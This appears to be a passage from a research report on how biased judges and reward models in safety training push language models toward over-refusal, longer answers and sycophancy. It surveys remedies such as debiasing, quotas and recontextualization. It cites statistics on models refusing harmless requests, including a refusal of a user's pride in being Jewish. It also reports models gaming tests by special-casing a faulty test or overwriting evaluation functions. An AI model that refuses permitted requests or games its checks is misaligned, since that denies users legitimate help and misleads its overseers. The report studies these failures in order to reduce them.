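OpenAI tested the approach with two pairs of models. The controlled pair used a setup like o4-mini's, with the same architecture, pretraining data and other training, so that only the safety training was meant to differ. One model learned when to refuse, and the other learned to give safe completions. The second pair was the released models o3 and GPT-5 Thinking, which differ in many other ways. In both pairs, OpenAI found that safe-completion training made the models safer on ambiguous requests and more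 helpful overall.

The controlled pair makes it hard to attribute these gains to a more capable base model or to more data. This comparison is the strongest evidence from any laboratory that what developers reward in safety training affects how evasive the model becomes. But OpenAI replaced the whole safety-training procedure, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the change came from the judge and how much from the examples the model learned to imitate. The experiment also compares two deliberate policies, and the judge wasn't known to be making a mistake under either one.

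### How often models refuse harmless requests

If safety training necessarily traded helpfulness for harmlessness, models that give fewer harmful answers would refuse more harmless requests. Al Hasan and Biswas looked for this pattern in their 2026 audit of 21 open models. The table shows the OR-Bench results for five of those models.

| Model | Refuses harmless prompts | Answers harmful prompts unsafely |
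| --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 0.26% | 29.71% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.80% | 0.16% |
| Falcon3-7B | 9.47% | 0.00% |
| Llama-3-8B | 11.12% | 0.30% |
| Airavata-7B | 40.70% | 11.70% |

Qwen-2.5-7B did well on both measures, and Airavata-7B did badly on both. Across all 21 models, the correlation between the rates of harmful answers and refusals was −0.03. With so few models, the true correlation could still be as strong as −0.4 or +0.4, so the audit doesn't prove that the rates are unrelated. It does show that a model can have a low rate of harmful answers without a high rate of refusals, as OpenAI also found with o1.

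Refusal rates depend heavily on the benchmark. Llama-3-8B refused 11.12% of the harmless prompts in OR-Bench but only 4.22% of those in XSTest, while Qwen-2.5-7B refused 0.80% and 0.44%, respectively. BOLD's prompts, ordinary openings drawn from Wikipedia, are even less provocative, and Llama-3-8B refused 2.80% of them. Meta's figure of 0.05% for Llama 2 came from another set of prompts, so comparing it with these numbers would not show whether Llama models have become more or less cautious.

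On a single benchmark, refusal rates look fairly stable within each model family. Llama-2-7B refused 6.62% of the harmless prompts in ToxiGen, a collection of statements about social groups, and the newer Llama-3.1-8B refused 8.61%. Refusal rates for Qwen models stayed low through several generations. Al Hasan and Biswas suggest that each family's post-training goals explain this better than its size or architecture. But the difference in refusal rates between families was not quite statistically significant. A company that keeps its goals from one generation to the next may also keep its judge, its annotators' guidelines and much of its data, so the audit can't separate their effects from those of the goals.

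Average refusal rates also hide differences between groups. Llama-3.1-8B refused 16.32% of harmless ToxiGen prompts that mentioned Jewish people and 11.52% of those that mentioned Latinos. In one case, a user expressed pride in being Jewish, and Llama-3-8B replied that it couldn't provide a response that might seem discriminatory. A judge that treats group names as a warning sign could produce this pattern by selecting refusals for training, but so could safety data in which those names appear mostly in hateful prompts.

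These rates come from open models, most of them small and none at the current frontier. They also count only outright refusals. The audit's graders sorted each answer into refusal, safe compliance or unsafe compliance, so a reply about paracetamol that discussed the risks at length but never stated the dose could be graded as safe compliance.

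## Trials of remedies

A remedy for judge bias can also test what caused a trait. Developers can correct the judge, then train the same model on the answers the judge now approves from the same pool. If the trait stops growing, the judge's selection was making it grow. The test fails if the correction goes too far and makes the judge penalize the trait, because the trait would then become rarer even if the judge had never favoured it. Researchers also often measure only the judge's accuracy and never train a model, which leaves the cause untested.

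### Judges that reconsider their verdicts

Yang, Bao and colleagues (2025), in *Any Large Language Model Can Be a Reliable Judge*, trained a separate model to check a judge's verdicts. This reasoning-based bias detector reads the question, the answers and the verdict, and writes an analysis of whether a bias could explain the verdict. If it flags a bias, the judge reads the analysis and decides again. The detector learned from about 1,670 examples of four biases: toward longer answers, an answer's position, a supposed majority opinion, and a cheerful tone.

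An 8-billion-parameter detector raised the accuracy of eight judges by 18.5 percentage points on average. Most of the gain came from the length test, where GPT-4o went from 71.6% to 91.2% and a small Llama model from 20.2% to 92.0%. That test was extreme, since the right answer to each mathematics problem was just the final number and the wrong one was a full solution. On the length tests of two outside benchmarks, the same detector raised average accuracy by only 1 and 2 points, while a 14-billion-parameter version raised it by 11 and 7.

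In the length test, the wrong answer was always longer, so a detector could do well by always choosing the shorter one. Yang and colleagues checked for this by building questions on which the longer answer was always right. A detector trained only on yes-or-no labels got every one of these wrong, while the detector that wrote out its reasoning still did well.

In *The Judge Can Debias Itself*, the judge gives a verdict, critiques its own verdict for a named bias, and decides again. This self-debiasing improved results in 20 of 21 combinations of three judges and seven biases, by up to 15 points. Yang and colleagues' detector, by contrast, made judges worse in five of nine tests on biases it hadn't been trained on. Self-debiasing was weakest against invented citations, which misled Claude Opus 4.6 in 106 of 500 cases. It corrected 28 of those errors, while a warning in the original instructions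 corrected 62. The critique often identified the citation as fabricated but still labelled the verdict unbiased.

*Judging the Judges* (2026) compared several debiasing strategies on five judges, and the best strategy depended on the judge. Five of 20 statistical tests showed a significant benefit, and two remained significant after correction for the number of tests.

None of these experiments trained a model with the corrected judge, so they show that judges can improve but don't test whether a model trained with the improved judge also improves.

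### Editing a reward model

A reward model that only outputs a score can't reconsider its verdict, but researchers can change how it computes the score. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, worked on the list of numbers, h, from which a reward model calculates an answer's score. They averaged h over answers with some feature, such as extra length, and over answers without it. The difference between the averages, scaled to length one, gives a direction p, which they then removed:

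h_new = h − (p · h) p

Here p · h measures how far the answer lies in that direction. Two answers that differ only along p now get the same score.

This remedy was tested on five reward models. An older one favoured long answers, but several newer ones penalized them, sometimes preferring a short wrong answer to a long correct one. The developers of the newer models had tried to remove length bias from the training data and had apparently overcorrected. Removing the direction reduced both biases, as well as a penalty for expressing uncertainty. Before the edit, putting "I'm not entirely sure" in front of a correct answer lowered accuracy by an average of 22.6%.

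The method did not work for sycophancy. When a user suggested a wrong answer, the reward models favored that answer on 24% to 63% of the questions they otherwise got right. Fein and colleagues could not reduce this without also making the models less likely to favor correct suggestions, or causing some other harm.

They did not train a language model either, but they tested best-of-64 selection on new prompts. The average correlation between length and score among answers to the same prompt fell from 0.10 to 0.04. If length and score are jointly normal, the length of the selected answers would differ from the average by about 0.09 standard deviations instead of 0.23.

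### Training with a corrected judge

Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026), in *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, used DPO to train Llama 3 and Gemma 2 on pairs of answers. The judge, a reward model, picked the best and worst of five answers to each of 60,000 prompts. Every version of the judge picked from the same answers. The table gives the average length, in characters, of the trained models' answers.

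| Judge | Llama 3 | Gemma 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before training | 1,968 | 1,507 |
| FsfairX, uncorrected | 2,368 | 1,931 |
| FsfairX, length penalty | 1,881 | 1,611 |
| FsfairX, length trend subtracted | 1,929 | 1,522 |
| FsfairX, neurons edited | 2,345 | 1,923 |
| GRM, uncorrected | 2,193 | 1,779 |
| GRM, length penalty | 1,571 | 1,400 |
| GRM, length trend subtracted | 2,119 | 1,659 |
| GRM, neurons edited | 2,201 | 1,739 |

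The length penalty takes a fixed amount off the score for every character. Subtracting the length trend means estimating the typical score at each length and taking it off each answer's score. With FsfairX, this removed almost all the growth in length, so the growth came from the judge's selection and not from DPO itself. The growth may not all have been bias, because some longer answers may have been better. The subtraction also removes credit for useful length.

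With GRM, subtracting the trend left more than half of the growth in answer length, perhaps because the estimate missed part of the trend or because GRM rewards other features that go with length. The fixed penalty instead left models trained with GRM giving shorter answers than before training. Llama's raw win rate against GPT-4 Turbo fell from 47.5% to 40.2%, but its win rate with a statistical correction for length rose from 37.5% to 44.5%.

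Shinoda and colleagues developed a method that edits the neurons in a reward model most closely associated with length, bold text and similar features. It replaces the activity of these neurons, fewer than 2% of the total, with typical values. Win rates improved in most cases, but answer length hardly changed. The edit had hardly changed the judges' length bias either, raising their accuracy by only about 0.1 points on test pairs where the better answer was shorter.

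Different corrections for length bias can favour different answer lengths. In *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025), the proposed correction made a reward model pick shorter answers under best-of-n sampling, while an earlier method, ODIN, mostly shifted its picks to medium-length answers.

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking the Critic*, tested corrections of different strengths for a judge that scored long mathematics solutions too low. The judge was a network trained to predict whether a solution would turn out correct. They used its score as the reward in reinforcement learning on a 4-billion-parameter model. They measured each correction as a percentage of the gap in score between right and wrong solutions.

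| Strength of correction | Change in length | Best accuracy | Final accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | −35% | 23.8% | 17.1% |
| 16% | −4% | 24.2% | 22.1% |
| 34% | +13% | 25.4% | 19.6% |
| 56% | +34% | 29.2% | 16.2% |

Solutions became shorter under the uncorrected judge and longer under the strongest correction, so the model was following whatever length preference the judge still had. Each setup had a single run of 87 to 257 steps, and three of the four runs ended below the starting model's score of 21.2% on the same test.

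Li and colleagues then combined a strong correction with a pass-or-fail threshold. Solution length stayed within 13% of its starting value for 310 steps, since a solution that had already passed gained nothing from a higher score. With the threshold alone, solutions became 20% shorter in 100 steps. A developer who filters with a fixed threshold may therefore have some protection against drift, but still needs to correct the bias.

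### Weaker selection

The simplest change to selection is to have the judge choose from fewer answers. With the judge that scores refusals about 1.1 standard deviations higher, best-of-4 raises refusals from 20% to 40% of the training set, while best-of-2 raises them to 29% but loses almost half of the gain in score. Running the same loop at several values of n is still a useful way to test whether the judge causes a trait. At n = 1 the judge has no influence, so that run is the random-answer control, and a trait imported from the judge should grow as n rises.

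*High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* (2026) provides some indirect evidence. It selected preference pairs by their estimated effect on training instead of with a judge. In the full pool, the preferred answer was the shorter one in 40.3% of pairs. When the researchers kept only a tenth of the pairs, this share was 39.9% with random selection but 45.3%, 57.2% and 80.6% with three selection methods, none of which was designed to select for length.

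### Matched selection and quotas

Developers can also prevent the judge from choosing between refusals and direct answers. With four candidates per prompt, they would draw one at random, note whether it is a refusal, and keep the highest-scoring candidate of that kind. If the model refuses a prompt 20% of the time, 20% of the kept answers will be refusals, however strongly the judge favours them. Selection is weaker, however, because each kept answer is chosen from fewer candidates. If scores are normally distributed and the two kinds score equally well, the kept answers average 0.79 standard deviations above the mean instead of 1.03.

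The equivalent for a pass-or-fail judge is a quota. In the refusal example, the judge accepts 190 refusals and 560 direct answers out of 1,000. To hold refusals at 20%, the developers would keep all 560 direct answers but only 140 refusals. Refusals would stay at 20% in later rounds instead of reaching 54% after five rounds.

The same quota also discards correct refusals. Suppose the 1,000 answers are to people asking how to poison someone, and a good judge accepts 95% of the 200 refusals and 5% of the 800 answers that comply. Without a quota, the training set has 190 refusals and 40 harmful answers, so the share of refusals rises from 20% to 83%. A quota that held the share at 20% would keep only 10 of the 190 refusals alongside the 40 harmful answers.

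A quota holds refusals at the starting model's rate, so it also stops a good judge from reducing needless refusals. Developers could set separate quotas for harmless and dangerous requests, but they would need a classifier to sort the requests. If the classifier mistook the paracetamol question for a dangerous one, the wrong quota would apply.

Researchers have tried partial versions of matching for length. SERL compares only answers of similar length, and Meta-Rewarding prefers the shortest of several high-scoring answers. *Data Selection for LLM Alignment Using Fine-Grained Preferences* (2025) intervenes earlier, when training the reward models. It separates pairs in which the preferred answer is longer from those in which it is shorter, and balances its sampling between the two groups.

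Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2025) ran the closest trial of a quota in *Debiasing Online Preference Learning via Preference Feature Preservation*. They described people's preferences by 25 features, such as conciseness and vividness, and tried to keep the mix of features constant over four rounds of DPO. They used a classifier to assign features to each new prompt in the original proportions, then instructed the model through a system prompt to write with those features. After the fourth round, answers averaged 1,187 characters, compared with 2,412 for the same training method without the feature mix. Adding a length penalty to a similar method reduced the average only from 1,709 to 1,689.

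The varied system prompts seem to explain most of the difference. Holding the original mix constant probably wasn't the main reason, because answers still averaged only 1,211 characters when Kim and colleagues assigned features at random.

An equal quota of accepted answers per prompt addresses a different problem, the loss of hard prompts. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* mentions keeping one answer per prompt as an option for developers to test. Developers can also keep sampling a hard problem until they have enough accepted answers, which the results of Tong and colleagues suggest is feasible in mathematics. This can backfire if the judge is biased. If a safety judge rejects every direct answer to questions about overdoses, many of those questions drop out of the training set. Sampling until every question fills its quota would bring them all back with only refusals as answers.

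### Changing the prompts used in training

*Recontextualization Mitigates Specification Gaming Without Modifying the Specification* (2026) tests a remedy that leaves the judge unchanged. The model writes its answers under a prompt that discourages some misbehaviour, and the judge scores them. The model then trains on the selected answers, with the original prompt replaced by one that permits the misbehaviour. This is meant to teach the model to behave well even when it has permission not to. The LessWrong experiment did the reverse, removing a permissive prompt before training, and the model cheated more.

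Three of the trials used selection followed by fine-tuning. In the first, a judge scored GPT-4.1-mini's answers by crude measures such as keywords, and the model trained on the best of 50. Ordinary training made the model exploit these measures more than it had before training, while recontextualization made it exploit them less. Using the same prompt to generate the answers and to train on them did not work, even when the prompt discouraged the exploit.

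In the second trial, GPT-4.1-mini wrote programs for problems that each had one incorrect test, and was then trained on the programs that passed the most tests. Ordinary training made the model special-case the incorrect test more often, and recontextualization prevented the increase.

In the third trial, the judge rewarded both quality and sycophancy over three rounds. Ordinary training made models sycophantic on questions that invited it, and recontextualization reduced this effect while keeping quality similar. The method also kept models from learning to overwrite the functions that evaluate their code.

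After recontextualization, the model in the sycophancy trial followed precise instructions correctly about 55.5% of the time, compared with 57.6% after ordinary training. The method also makes it harder to get a model to misbehave on request, which testers sometimes need to do. In the trial with incorrect tests, changing the prompts helped even when the judge selected nothing, so suppressing a trait this way does not prove that selection caused it.

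For over-refusal, developers can instead add harmless requests to the training data, but these have to resemble the requests that a model wrongly refuses. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) took harmful training prompts, extracted the phrases that had come to trigger refusals, and wrote harmless requests around them. The words "inject" and "drop", for example, are ordinary in database work. Safety training with 248 of these requests caused much less over-refusal than training with about 22,000 general ones.

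### Checks between rounds

A developer who tests only dangerous requests can miss a large rise in refusals of harmless ones. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on its own refusals of harmful political requests. The model's rate of unsafe answers fell from 26.3% to 0.14%, but its refusals of harmless requests in XSTest rose from 2% to 74%. The training was meant to increase refusals, so this isn't evidence of a biased judge, but it shows that training a model to refuse harmful requests can also make it refuse many harmless ones.

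Testing the model on harmless requests after every round would catch a change this large. A slower rise is easier to miss if developers compare each model only with the previous one. If a model refuses 2% of these requests and a judge's bias multiplies the odds of refusal by 1.357 per round, the refusal rate reaches 2.7% after one round. That rise is about the size of the chance error in a test with 1,000 prompts. The rate reaches 8.6% after five rounds, so developers should also compare each new model with the original.

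A second judge from another model family helps with some biases. In *Judging the Judges*, Llama preferred longer answers and Claude shorter ones, so disagreement between them could reveal that answers are getting longer or shorter. But all five judges had a style bias, so comparing their verdicts would not reveal it.

Text optimization can sometimes reveal a trait that readers and judges both miss. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* introduces SALVE, a method that searches for a system prompt that makes the training data more probable. If a model generated the data under a hidden prompt, no other prompt should predict the data better on average. SALVE first learns a prompt made of numbers instead of words, leaving the model's weights unchanged. It then prompts the model to repeat its system prompt in words, and builds the reply one sentence at a time, keeping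 the versions that best predict the data.

In 18 of 20 runs, SALVE identified a model's favourite animal from number lists the model had written. The test most relevant to judges used 25,000 preference pairs, selected from 740,000 because an instruction to be sycophantic, or one to be malicious, made the preferred answer more likely. DPO on these pairs made five models more sycophantic or more malicious. For almost all the models, at least one of three SALVE runs recovered a prompt that let an auditing model identify the trait. Prompts recovered from randomly chosen pairs almost never pointed to either trait.

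Single runs are less reliable. One run on the sycophancy data produced only a remark about recommending a film to a friend. The researchers also built each dataset around one strong trait, whereas answers accepted by an ordinary judge would differ from rejected ones in many ways, including quality. A short prompt might describe only the most obvious difference.

### Biases that nobody has named

Most of these remedies require someone to identify the bias first. A length penalty needs a measure of length, a quota for refusals needs a way to recognise them, and Fein and colleagues' edit needs examples with and without the feature. Kim and colleagues warn that their fixed list of features can't remove every bias.

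*The Judge Can Debias Itself* tests how much it matters whether a critique names the bias it is looking for. Claude Opus 4.6 critiqued its own verdicts for either a named bias or "any systematic bias". Averaged over seven biases, the named critique improved results by 3.1 points and the general one by 1.8. The paper calls the general critique nearly as effective, but on length bias it gained only 0.8 points, compared with 4.6 for the named one. By contrast, in the recontextualization trial with crude scoring measures, a general instruction to overfit to the evaluation criteria worked better than one describing the specific exploit.

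Developers can weaken selection or mix in original data without first naming a bias, but both remedies slow the growth of every trait the judge favours, including quality. SALVE can suggest a name for a trait, but developers would still have to decide whether the trait is a bias or something they want.
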